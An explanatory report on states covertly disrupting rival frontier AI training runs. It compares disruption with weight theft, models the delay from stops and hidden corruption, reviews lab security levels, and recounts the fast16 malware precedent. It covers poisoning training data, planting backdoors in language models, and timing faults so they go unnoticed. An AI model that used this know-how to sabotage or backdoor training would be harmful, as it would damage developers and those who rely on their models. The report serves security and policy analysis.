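# Covert disruption of frontier AI training runs as an alternative to stealing model weights

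## Why would a state disrupt a training run if it cannot steal the model?

Covert disruption of an AI training run means deliberately delaying or degrading a model while its developer is still making it, without revealing who is responsible. The idea comes from the study of rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China, over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most work on the security of these models concerns theft, in which a foreign intelligence service copies the finished model and runs it at home. A smaller, newer body of work considers a service that cannot steal a copy, or has little use for one, and tries to slow its rival instead.

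### How a training run works

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic first collects text, code, images and other data, much of it from the public internet, and uses programs to filter out some of it. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (four tokens make about three words). The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training changes those numbers until the model predicts the data well.

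The work takes place on a cluster, meaning the accelerators, network, storage and control software that work together on one training run. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI training, of which GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known. At every step the cluster passes a batch of tokens through the model, which predicts each next token from the ones before it, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. The software then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the change in the loss that a small change in that weight would cause, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

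new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far each step shifts the weights. Methods used in practice are more elaborate but have the same core. A run is open to interference because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so an error can carry forward. The accelerators also have to pool their results at regular intervals, so one slow or faulty chip can delay many healthy ones.

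Pre-training, the first and broadest stage, runs through the whole data collection over weeks or months. Post-training then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material: sample answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and practice tasks with automatic scoring. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI models, notes that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an outsider can reach pre-training far more easily. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which training can restart, and records the loss at each one. If a component breaks, the engineers return to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Training ends with the finished weights, and anyone who has them can run the model.

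The training costs cited in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, give a sense of what a model's weights are worth: $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The report used an estimate that producing a thousand tokens with finished weights cost less than half a cent. The great expense is in training, which happens before there is a finished model to steal and produces a file measured in terabytes.

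### What theft buys and what disruption buys

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things: a supply of accelerators to run the model, and the architecture, which is the fixed structure into which the weights fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief then has a capability that the victim paid to develop, while the victim keeps its own copy of the model and loses only its lead.

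Disruption adds nothing to the attacker's own capability. Suppose that laboratory B leads the field, that laboratory C in a third country trails it by three months, and that state A's own laboratory trails it by six. If A steals B's weights and has the chips to run them, A draws level with B at once and overtakes C. If A instead delays B by four months, A still trails B by two months, and C takes the lead, one month ahead of B. The gain is also temporary, because B repairs the fault and starts its next run under tighter controls, and A has to begin again.

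A state that could steal the weights would usually do so, and the obvious reason to disrupt a training run instead is that the weights are out of reach. But even a state capable of stealing them may prefer disruption if it has drawn level with its rival, because the rival's weights then offer it little and delaying the rival may help it a great deal. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, argued that the incentive to sabotage rises steeply once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, because a side that loses time then might never catch up. She could not say whether a victim would have to recover within days, weeks or months. Her argument depends on research gains compounding very fast. If they compound slowly, losing a month would set the victim back only a month, and few states would run much risk to cause that.

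A state might also disrupt a training run out of fear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state has reason to fear a rival's vastly more powerful AI whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Stealing a copy helps a state that expects the rival to keep control, because it restores the balance of power, but it does not protect a state that expects the rival to lose control. It arguably increases that danger by giving the same dangerous system a second owner. Disrupting training at least delays the system, though it does not make the next attempt safer.

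A state with these motives may also have a reason to hold back. An intruder with enough access to spoil a run can often watch it too, and an intelligence service that uses that access for sabotage risks losing its view of the rival's programme. Theft may therefore come first and disruption later. Thiergart points out that algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a model, can be as small as a few lines of code, and that their theft can expose a company to better-informed sabotage later.

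### The ladder of measures

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the ways to stop a rival's AI project by severity. The mildest is espionage, which means quietly collecting details about the project. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Overt cyberattacks follow, for example on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, where the victim can tell it is under attack. Physical attacks on data centres are more severe, and the most severe measures are broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the prospect of these measures would deter states from racing for dominance, which is a separate matter from whether the sabotage would work.

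Individual acts do not fit the rungs as neatly as this suggests. The paper's diagram puts the theft of weights on the same rung as the covert degradation of training runs, although theft raises the attacker's capability and degradation lowers the victim's. The diagram also puts cyberattacks on power plants on the overt rung, while the text elsewhere lists undermining cooling or power among methods, some of which "leave few overt signs of intrusion". Both can be right, because an attacker may be able to hide the cause of a power failure even though the people whose machines have stopped will notice the failure.

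This section covers covert disruption and the less conspicuous forms of overt disruption. It includes four options short of physical attack: breaking into the cluster's systems, interfering with power and cooling, tampering with accelerators before delivery, and corrupting training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, partly because training runs vary in outcome even when nothing has gone wrong, which helps hide an attacker's interference. They state this briefly and don't test it. The same variation also makes it hard for an attacker to tell how much the interference achieved, if anything, without being able to predict how the run would have turned out otherwise.

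### Sabotage and subversion

Information security specialists classify harms by whether they damage confidentiality (the secrecy of information), integrity (its freedom from unauthorised change) or availability (the readiness of a system when its owner needs it). Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, poisoning training data breaches integrity, and cutting power to the cluster breaches availability. Covert disruption can therefore succeed completely without exposing any secrets.

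Banerjee and Aarne think that integrity receives too little attention and that market incentives protect availability, because outages lose revenue and customers. That reasoning applies better to a service with paying users than to a training run, which has none yet. But idle accelerators are expensive, so developers still have a financial reason to keep a run going.

Attacks on integrity can be divided into model sabotage and model subversion. Model sabotage makes a model less capable: less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes a model serve the attacker, for instance through a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a chosen trigger activates. The same technique, such as slipping harmful examples into the data, can serve either purpose. But a saboteur wants the run to fail or disappoint, while a subverter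 needs it to succeed, because hidden control over a model is useful only if people use the model.

*AI Integrity* describes sabotage as fairly easy to detect, because a weakened model does worse on benchmarks, the standard tests of capability. Banerjee is more guarded in a shorter companion post, writing that some attacks might hurt a model in real use without lowering its test scores, and that engineers may struggle to find out why scores have fallen. Both discussions are mainly about poisoned data. *AI Integrity* leaves aside attacks that only slow the training infrastructure, though it calls them "quite plausible", especially during an intense arms race.

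Banerjee and Aarne agree with sceptics, in a footnote, that states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging AI at current levels of capability. They see no urgent race between the United States and China to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), and they think AI is not yet instrumental to developing weapons. States have historically aimed sabotage at military technology or critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to come to resemble both, and they would expect sabotage at that point.

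Both of their reasons apply to a particular period, which may be short. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of rules for protecting laboratories against states, for a company that is close to automating its own research. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and write that states have strong incentives to acquire such capabilities "or prevent rivals from doing so". There is little evidence from past behaviour. Banerjee knows of few public cases of states sabotaging one another's technology programmes and suggests that the most successful operations never come to light. Banerjee may be right, but the public record would look much the same if states hardly ever tried.

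### Why protection against theft leaves disruption open

To steal weights over a network, an attacker has to get a large file out. Banerjee and Aarne use the example of a model with five trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file would be ten terabytes. If hardware at the network boundary limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second (an illustrative figure), sending the file out would take about two and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit of this kind, intended to hold even if other security measures fail.

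A saboteur does not need to move large amounts of data. They must either get a harmful influence into the cluster or cause a failure in something outside it that the cluster depends on. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, researchers at Anthropic planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights with 250 documents, or about a megabyte of text at their average length. A backdoor is a narrow change, and the result does not establish that so little text could make a model generally worse. A laboratory can severely limit the data leaving its cluster but not the data entering it, because a training run consumes data. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want all external data held in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but they concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

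The usual yardstick for laboratory security has the same gap. RAND defined five security levels, each according to the attacker that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who look for easy openings or make a moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, of a kind they can carry out more than a hundred times a year.
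- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND based its security levels on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and excluded integrity and availability. If a lab truthfully reports that it meets SL4, its government therefore learns a good deal about how well the lab is protected against espionage, but much less about its protection against sabotage.

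Many of the measures behind the levels help against both theft and disruption, because an intruder or a corrupt employee needs similar access for either. The table sorts the main ones. Most appear in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, who extend RAND's top level to cover integrity and availability. Backup power and cooling are ordinary data-centre practice.

| Defence | Effect on theft | Effect on disruption |
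|---|---|---|
| Limit on data leaving the network | Slows copying of the weights, perhaps to the point of uselessness | None |
| Shielding against stray electronic signals | Prevents eavesdropping | None |
| Only approved and digitally signed code may run | Blocks copying tools | Blocks tools that would alter the run |
| Two-person control and vetting of staff | Hinders an insider who wants to copy | Hinders an insider who wants to tamper |
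| Checks on suppliers and inspection of hardware | May find parts that leak data | May find counterfeit or altered parts |
| Screening of incoming data | Some help, where hostile inputs could lead a model to leak | Removes some poisoned examples |
| Backup power and cooling | None | Carries the cluster through some outside failures |

Defences against theft and defences against sabotage overlap heavily for intrusion and hardware tampering, less for training data, and almost not at all for the electricity supply. Thiergart and colleagues recommend different construction rules for a site depending on whether its owner fears only theft or sabotage as well. They call for power-line conditioning to stop an eavesdropper from reading signals off the line, but this does not protect against a blackout.

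Strong protection against theft may make a disruption worse. At SL5, RAND would have operators put security ahead of availability, even if that means refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault. That makes sense for preventing theft, but it could lengthen an outage. The cap on outgoing data has a similar side effect. Sites that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may be infeasible under their limit. The run would then have to stay in one building and depend on that building's power and cooling.

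Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was her impression, since the companies do not publish such ratings. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) places them broadly at SL3, which is not designed to stop states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited launch. Using a model gives an attacker less than holding its weights would, but the episode suggests there were gaps in security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the task force behind the draft standard hopes to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029.

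In 2026, a leading cyber power that made stealing the weights a top priority might well succeed. It is more likely to fail in the late 2020s, if the defences arrive by then. If such a state chose disruption now, it would more likely be because it had already caught up, or feared what its rival was about to build, than because it could not steal the model. SL3 or SL4 security may already prevent less capable states from stealing the weights, but these states could still poison public data.

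### Effectiveness, detectability and deniability

The effectiveness of a disruption is measured by delay, the extra time the victim needs to reach the capability it would otherwise have reached. Stopping a run for a month causes delay directly. A run that finishes on time but produces a weaker model also causes delay, because the developer must spend time making up the difference, so both kinds of damage can be measured in the same way. Money also matters, mainly because a rich victim can spend it to recover some of the lost time.

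Detectability is harder to pin down, because the word covers three separate achievements. The victim has to notice that something is wrong, then recognise that somebody did it on purpose, and then name the author. Each step depends on the one before it, so the chances multiply:

P(author named) = P(fault noticed) × P(recognised as deliberate, once noticed) × P(author named, once recognised)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a victim notices 90% of the faults an attacker causes, recognises 30% of those as deliberate, and identifies the culprit in 30% of the cases it recognises. It would then name the culprit for only about 8% of all the faults. A single rating such as "hard to detect" would hide the differences between these stages. Operators would notice an interrupted power supply within seconds but may always take it for an accident. A slight corruption of the arithmetic might go unnoticed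 for weeks but be difficult to explain as an accident once they found it.

Noticing a fault, recognizing it as an attack and identifying the attacker also have different consequences. Engineers can begin repairs once they notice a fault, so the delay depends largely on how long that takes. Once they recognize an attack, they look for the intruder and may close off the access a second attempt would need. This can also lengthen the delay, because a developer who suspects tampering has to work out which checkpoints, chips and data it can still trust. Identifying the attacker does little to help repair the model, but a government needs to know who was responsible before it can retaliate.

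Deniability is the attacker's ability to keep its responsibility uncertain or officially unacknowledged. Attribution, for a government, means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act. Analysts may be confident long before ministers are willing to speak publicly, and a government that is sure may still stay silent to protect its sources or avoid having to respond. An operation can therefore stay deniable after the victim has worked out who was behind it.

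## How much time does a disrupted training run cost?

Ordinary failures stop a large training run many times. Developers have built recovery systems to handle these failures, and the same systems limit what a saboteur can achieve.

### How often runs fail anyway

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports on 54 days of pre-training on about 16,000 GPUs, during which the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or to change settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and GPUs alone caused well over half. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and power supplies three. The run was still doing useful work more than 90% of the time because software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly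 only three times.

Failures are this frequent because a cluster has so many parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between accelerators, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first network link would probably fail within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes. In most runs, one failed link can halt the whole run.

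Older runs often wasted more time, even though they were smaller. A 2024 survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, counts more than 40 interruptions in two weeks for Meta's OPT-175B model, which trained on only 992 GPUs, and reports that failures can take up as much as 56% of a run's total time. Newer runs lose much less. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs at the Chinese company that created TikTok. The run had 175 incidents, including 20 restarts that the engineers chose to make, and was productive for up to 97% of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs was productive for 95% to 97% of the time.

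Larger clusters may undo some of this progress. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes, and they found that restarting one takes up to ten minutes. With a ten-minute restart, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would be productive. To reduce the loss, they split the cluster into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model, and restart only the group that contains the broken part. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, the whole cluster stopped for about three minutes and ran with 11 of its 12 groups for another seven, which would raise the productive share to (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80%. This result is based on one short test at full size.

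The table compares these runs. Its last column is each day's unproductive time divided by the number of stops. For Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the daily count of stops assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Run | GPUs | Stops per day | Productive time | Time lost per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,000 | 8.6 | over 90% | under 17 minutes |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | 2 | up to 97% | 22 minutes or more |
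| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | 32,000 | 9 | 95–97% | 5 to 8 minutes |
| Same paper, estimate with full restarts | 100,000 | 80 | 44% | 10 minutes |
| Same paper, estimate with partial restarts | 100,000 | 80 | 80% | under 4 minutes |

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a 504-GPU cluster, describes hardware failures every few hours as a fundamental characteristic of large-scale training. An occasional stop caused by an attacker could therefore easily pass for an ordinary failure, but it would barely delay the run.

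### The cost of a visible stop

A run that stops openly resumes from its last checkpoint. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. Finding the fault and starting up again takes further time:

average loss per stop = ½ × checkpoint interval + restart time

With hourly checkpoints and a half-hour restart, each stop loses an average of one hour. If an attacker causes ten stops a day, the run makes progress for only 14 hours out of 24, and work that needs 90 uninterrupted days takes 90 × 24/14, or about 154 days, a delay of more than two months. But ten extra stops a day would more than double the rate of interruptions Meta recorded for Llama 3 and leave the cluster unproductive 42% of the time. Engineers would notice and start looking for the cause on the first day.

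Developers can also make each stop cheaper, most simply by saving more often. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer that shortened the interval before training a model of 123 billion weights, and then lost less work to rollbacks than in a run a month earlier. Saving takes time too, so there is a trade-off. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpointing, expresses it with a common measure of efficiency:

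effective training time ratio = training time / (training time + checkpoint time + recovery time)

Saving checkpoints more often shortens recovery but adds to the time spent saving. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues save a copy at every step while reducing efficiency by less than 0.9%. They hold the copies in the memory of machines in the cluster and send the data while the network is idle. A run that stops then loses almost no work, so nearly all of the delay comes from restarting. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost at most about eight minutes per stop. At eight minutes each, ten extra stops a day would stretch the 90-day run to about 95 days.

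The formula does not hold when stops are more frequent than checkpoints. Salpekar and colleagues write a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, but expect a failure every 18 minutes. A run that restarted from its last permanent checkpoint would often fail again before reaching the next one. In their design, a restarted group instead copies the current weights from a healthy group. Both recovery methods depend on usable copies surviving, which is one reason to store them in more than one place.

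An attacker could slow a run down instead of stopping it. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. A slowdown of that length that cut the speed by 10% would delay the run by about seven minutes. To delay a 90-day run by ten days, the attacker would have to keep the entire cluster at 90% of its normal speed throughout the run. Meta noticed that Llama 3 trained 1% to 2% slower at certain times of day and traced the drop to midday heat, so a steady 10% drop would stand out. Finding the machine responsible can be harder than noticing the slowdown, because all the machines slow down together.

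### The cost of hidden corruption

Some faults spoil a training run's results without stopping it. The accidental kind is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without raising an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, reports that this now happens regularly in large runs. Meta blamed it for six interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it occurred once every week or two while training its Gemini models.

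A serious fault of this kind does its damage while the cluster appears healthy. Because the error carries forward, every later checkpoint contains the damage, and going back to the latest one no longer helps. The developers have to return to the last copy saved before the corruption began:

loss = (day of discovery − day of last clean checkpoint) + days of diagnosis

Suppose corruption begins on day 20 of a 90-day run and the engineers discover it on day 60. They need five days to find the source, then restart on day 65 from a clean checkpoint saved on day 20. They lose 45 days, and the run ends on day 135. If they had kept only one checkpoint a week, the last clean one would date from day 14 and they would lose 51 days. If they had deleted every checkpoint after 30 days, the oldest would date from day 30 and would already contain the damage. They would have to start the run over, 65 days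 late.

Keeping old checkpoints is therefore a cheap defence. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports saving 360 checkpoints while training an open model with 65 billion weights. A frontier model's checkpoints are much larger. At an illustrative ten terabytes each, 360 would fill 3.6 petabytes. Storing them would still cost little compared with weeks of a large cluster's time.

The five days allowed for diagnosis are a guess, though accidental faults give some guidance. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 stops, all due to numerical errors or silent corruption, to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to multiple days. In a case at ByteDance, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to identify the faulty machines. A fault designed to mislead engineers would presumably take longer to diagnose.

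The forty days of concealment are a much bigger assumption. How long a fault could stay hidden depends on the checks the developer runs during training. A developer that compared results between machines every day might find the same fault on day 21 and lose six days.

Forty-five days is also close to the maximum loss in this example, because the developer can keep training the damaged model. If ten more days of training would bring it up to standard, the developer can lose ten days instead of forty-five. The loss is the time needed to repeat the work or to fix the weakness, whichever is shorter. An engineer who suspects sabotage may still prefer to repeat the work, since whoever weakened the model could also have planted a backdoor.

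### Why secrecy matters more than force

If each visible stop delays the training run by one hour, an attacker would need 1,080 stops to delay it by 45 days. Shutting down the whole cluster could cause the same delay, but only if the victim somehow failed to restore it sooner. A visible attack has to keep causing damage for the delay to grow. A single hidden fault could also delay the run by 45 days, because it adds a day of delay for every day that nobody notices it.

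A larger error can even cause a shorter delay. In the example, if an error sends the training loss sharply up, the developer might notice it on day 22, lose two days of work and spend five more on diagnosis. A smaller error that lasts until day 60 would cause a delay more than six times as long. But if the error is too small, it hardly harms the model, and the developer keeps the model.

The attacker therefore needs a fault serious enough that the victim will discard weeks of work once it is found, but mild enough to go unnoticed during those weeks. Such faults may exist, but an attacker would struggle to produce one deliberately. An error's effect depends on where in the model it occurs and how training responds to it, and the attacker cannot test it on the victim's cluster first. An attacker who wants to be sure of causing a delay would probably have to accept that the victim will notice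 the disruption.

### What shortens the delay

Operators keep spare machines ready for ordinary breakdowns. The K2 team had four spare servers for a cluster of 60. ByteDance sets its reserve to cover 99% of the simultaneous failures it expects, or four machines for a cluster of 1,024. Reserves of this size let operators replace broken machines quickly, but they cannot recover weeks of lost training.

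To shorten the delay, the developer needs a second cluster. If the victim in the example repeats its 40 lost days of training on twice as many accelerators, the repeat takes 20 days at best, and the total delay falls from 45 days to 25. A large company can take the extra machines from smaller projects or from the service it sells to customers, so part of the damage is lost revenue.

Repeating the lost work may also take less time because the software has improved. ByteDance's engineers kept tuning their code during two large runs, and the clusters ended up 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as at the start. If the victim's code had become 1.25 times as fast since the first attempt, repeating 40 days of training would take 32 days.

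Research also continues during a delay. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year, again an illustrative rate. Over 65 days, the compute needed falls by about 12%. A developer restarting the 90-day run from scratch then needs only about 80 days, which reduces the delay from 65 days to 55. A developer might also abandon the damaged run and move on to the next model, which it would have trained anyway.

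Other developers matter too, if the attacker wants to slow a whole country. Suppose that the leading laboratory loses four months and that a second laboratory in the same country was only two months behind it. The country then loses two months:

national delay = the smaller of the victim's delay and its lead over the next domestic developer

To gain the full four months, the attacker would have to disrupt both laboratories and risk exposure twice. This is a considerable obstacle against the United States, where several companies train frontier models. It would be less of an obstacle against a country with a single leading project.

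### Does one final run still matter?

The calculations so far assume that a laboratory's progress comes from one long run, but much of the work happens outside it. Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's platform in three months, and the great majority must have been small. Researchers use small runs to find out which methods are worth trying in a large one, and they keep what they learn even if the large run fails.

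Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses automatically scored practice tasks, further weakens the link between lost time and lost capability. It can start from last year's pre-trained model, so a laboratory whose new pre-training run has failed can keep improving the old model and may lose less capability than the length of the delay suggests.

Hidden corruption in pre-training can also spread to everything built on it. If the engineers in the example found the fault only on day 120, a month into post-training, they would have to go back to day 20 and lose 105 days, including all the post-training. Visible stops affect post-training much as they affect pre-training. *LayerCheck* simulates the post-training of a small model with failures from 36 seconds to three hours apart, and measures the damage with the same ratio of productive time.

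Tampering with experiments might lead researchers to drop a good method or spend months on a bad one, and restoring a checkpoint would not recover the lost time. But researchers repeat important experiments, often on other machines, and they tend to re-examine a method that fails without explanation. There is no good estimate of how much time such errors would waste.

For a laboratory that depends mostly on experiments, lost compute may be a better guide than the date on which a run ends. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the rivalry between the two countries, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If that relation holds for smaller differences, it gives a rough conversion:

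delay = log₁₀(compute before / compute after) × 1 to 2 years

As a rule of thumb, permanently losing half of all compute would cause a delay of about four to seven months, and permanently losing a fifth would cause a delay of one to two months. A disruption that lasted a month would cause a much shorter delay.

### How long would physical destruction delay a country?

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates the delay from physical attacks on AI infrastructure. It starts from the effective compute (physical compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) needed to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. It combines a forecast of the world's AI compute, data on existing clusters, and a model of how software progress depends on compute. China's share of the world total starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the strikes, on the assumption that American controls restrict its imports,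 smuggling and remote access. The model then removes some of a country's compute and calculates how much later that country reaches the milestone.

Its mildest scenarios include strikes on only the largest data centres. Even destroying 50% to 90% of a country's current compute this way has little effect, because new compute arrives quickly. Suppose a country's compute would triple every year, from 1 unit to 3 and then 9. An attack destroys 0.9 units at the start, but deliveries continue as planned. After one year the country has 2.1 units instead of 3, which puts it four months behind schedule. After two years it has 8.1 units instead of 9 and is about five weeks behind.

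Destroying the most advanced chip factories works much better, with a peak delay nearly ten times as long, because it prevents chip deliveries. It works best early, because a country close to superintelligence has already installed most of the chips it needs. The medium scenario combines strikes on data centres and factories, which keeps the attack effective for longer. In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever the country adds each month, indefinitely.

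The resulting delays range from roughly one to five years. A strike in the last year before superintelligence would delay it by at most three years, and the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets. A country determined to continue would still build superintelligence eventually.

The victim can also centralise its remaining compute. In the model, the government gives 90% of all surviving and future compute to the leading developer, which uses it only for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium strike. After the weaker attacks on factories, it can leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

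An attack can leave the leader with more compute for research than it had before. Suppose the leader owns 20% of the country's compute and uses 37% of its share to serve customers, which is the model's starting figure. That leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 80% of all compute in the country. If nine-tenths of what remains goes to the leader's research, the leader has 18% of the original total for research.

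Several of the model's assumptions favour the defender. It assumes that the victim keeps to its original building schedule, but investors might well refuse to pay for new data centres after an attack, and the government would have to fund them instead. It also assumes that centralisation is fast and nearly complete, but merging the equipment of competing companies would take time and provoke resistance. The model counts only lost compute, not staff or power supply. Its central forecast, in which AI speeds up its own development, is also uncertain.

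For covert disruption, the results are best read as an upper bound on the delay from lost compute, because covert interference takes away only some of an accelerator's work for a time, while destroying it takes away all its future work. The longest delays also depend on wrecking chip factories or bombing new data centres as they open, which an attacker could hardly do in secret. The closest scenario to a covert operation is a one-time loss at the largest data centres, which causes little delay in the model. An operation against one cluster would therefore plausibly cause a delay of weeks or months.

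The ceiling is less reliable where the damage goes beyond compute. The model assumes that the country knows immediately what it has lost and can respond in the same month, whereas a developer with a hidden fault does not respond until it finds the fault. Until then, its government also has no reason to pool the country's compute. A long-hidden fault could therefore delay the leader longer than a small physical strike that prompted centralisation. The model also does not account for misleading experiments, since it assumes that software improves in line with compute. Any healthy accelerators that a suspicious developer sets aside for checking are also effectively lost for that period.

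## Have states secretly spoiled a rival's technical programme before?

A damaging fault that stays hidden for weeks is difficult to cause on purpose, but somebody seems to have managed something similar around 2005 with fast16, malware (harmful software) that made engineers' computers give wrong answers. About two years later, the United States and Israel began to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges with Stuxnet, the most famous sabotage software. Neither operation involved AI, and an employee, not a state, carried out the best-known sabotage of AI training. But these two operations are the closest precedents for a state that wants to slow a rival's technical programme without admitting it.

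### fast16: wrong answers from working computers

The American security company SentinelOne published the first public analysis of the malware in April 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes the malware's two main parts. One copies the malware to other computers on the same network. The other alters certain engineering programs as they load, so that they get some of their arithmetic wrong. The programs keep running and their files on the disk don't change, so the user sees only a believable result.

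SentinelOne could not tell at first which programs fast16 targeted, so its researchers checked a large collection of software from the period against the 101 rules that fast16 uses to recognise its targets. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, which models water. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added a similar program, AUTODYN.

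Both programs have many civilian uses, and a car designer with an infected computer would have got correct crash results. The tampering started only in a full simulation of a high-explosive blast, and only after the simulated material passed a certain density. According to Symantec, uranium can reach that density only in an implosion, when explosives squeeze the core of a nuclear bomb. Symantec concluded that the attackers were almost certainly trying to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

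Past that density, fast16 lowered the pressure that the program reported. In one version for LS-DYNA, the reduction started at zero and grew as the material became denser, so there would have been no sudden jump to alert the engineers. It would have reached 99% at a density the simulation did not need to reach. If the reduction grew linearly, a simulation that got a tenth of the way from the first density to the second would have shown a pressure about 10% too low.

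Analysts disagree about how the engineers would have interpreted the altered results. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* includes the view of David Albright, a physicist who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank on nuclear proliferation. He thinks that errors of 1% to 5% would not have looked unusual but would have convinced the engineers that their design was failing. Symantec is less sure, because the malware changed one output but not others that depend on it, and an expert might have noticed the mismatch. When Symantec ran a tampered simulation, the material also ended up more compressed than it should have been, which could make a bad design look good, so it is uncertain whether fast16 made designs look better or worse than they were.

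### Why a second computer would have confirmed the error

An engineer who doubts a result will usually run the calculation again on another computer. If each computer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a random error, the chance that both go wrong is one in a million, and the chance that both produce the same wrong number is smaller still. If the two results agree, the engineer can reasonably stop worrying about the hardware.

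That reasoning holds only if the two computers fail independently, and fast16 spread through the network so that both would make the same error. If the true pressure was 100 and the first infected computer gave 90, the second would also give 90. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, the SentinelOne researcher who found the malware, told NPR this was getting "the right wrong answer". *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026) reports him saying that the idea was to drive the engineers nuts. After the second run, they would stop suspecting the computer and start changing a design that may have been sound.

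SentinelOne points out that a check on a separate system would have defeated the operation. The malware's developers had built it to stay inside the target's network, so a clean computer elsewhere would have given a different answer. But a secret weapons programme has few outside computers it can safely use, and in 2005 its engineers had little reason to look for one. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that people still mostly trusted computers then.

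### How long fast16 stayed hidden

The main components have compilation timestamps from July and August 2005. The name first appeared in public in April 2017, in a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Somebody also uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products. Guerrero-Saade noticed the copy in 2019, but he and a colleague didn't work out what it did until 2026, with some help from AI. By then the file was almost 21 years old, and the antivirus products on VirusTotal still barely reacted to it. Banerjee's suggestion that the most successful sabotage never comes to light looks more plausible after this case, although one late discovery can't show how many others there are.

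Outsiders took 21 years to uncover the sabotage, but the engineers themselves may have noticed much sooner that something was wrong. Symantec found that fast16 could tamper with up to ten versions of the simulation software, and that the attackers apparently added support for an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the newer version and went back to the older one, and the attackers then added support for it. Zero Day adds that the attackers may have had regular intelligence on which version the engineers were using. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If this explanation is right, the engineers noticed the fault but didn't recognise it as deliberate, so they would have spent their time looking for the wrong cause.

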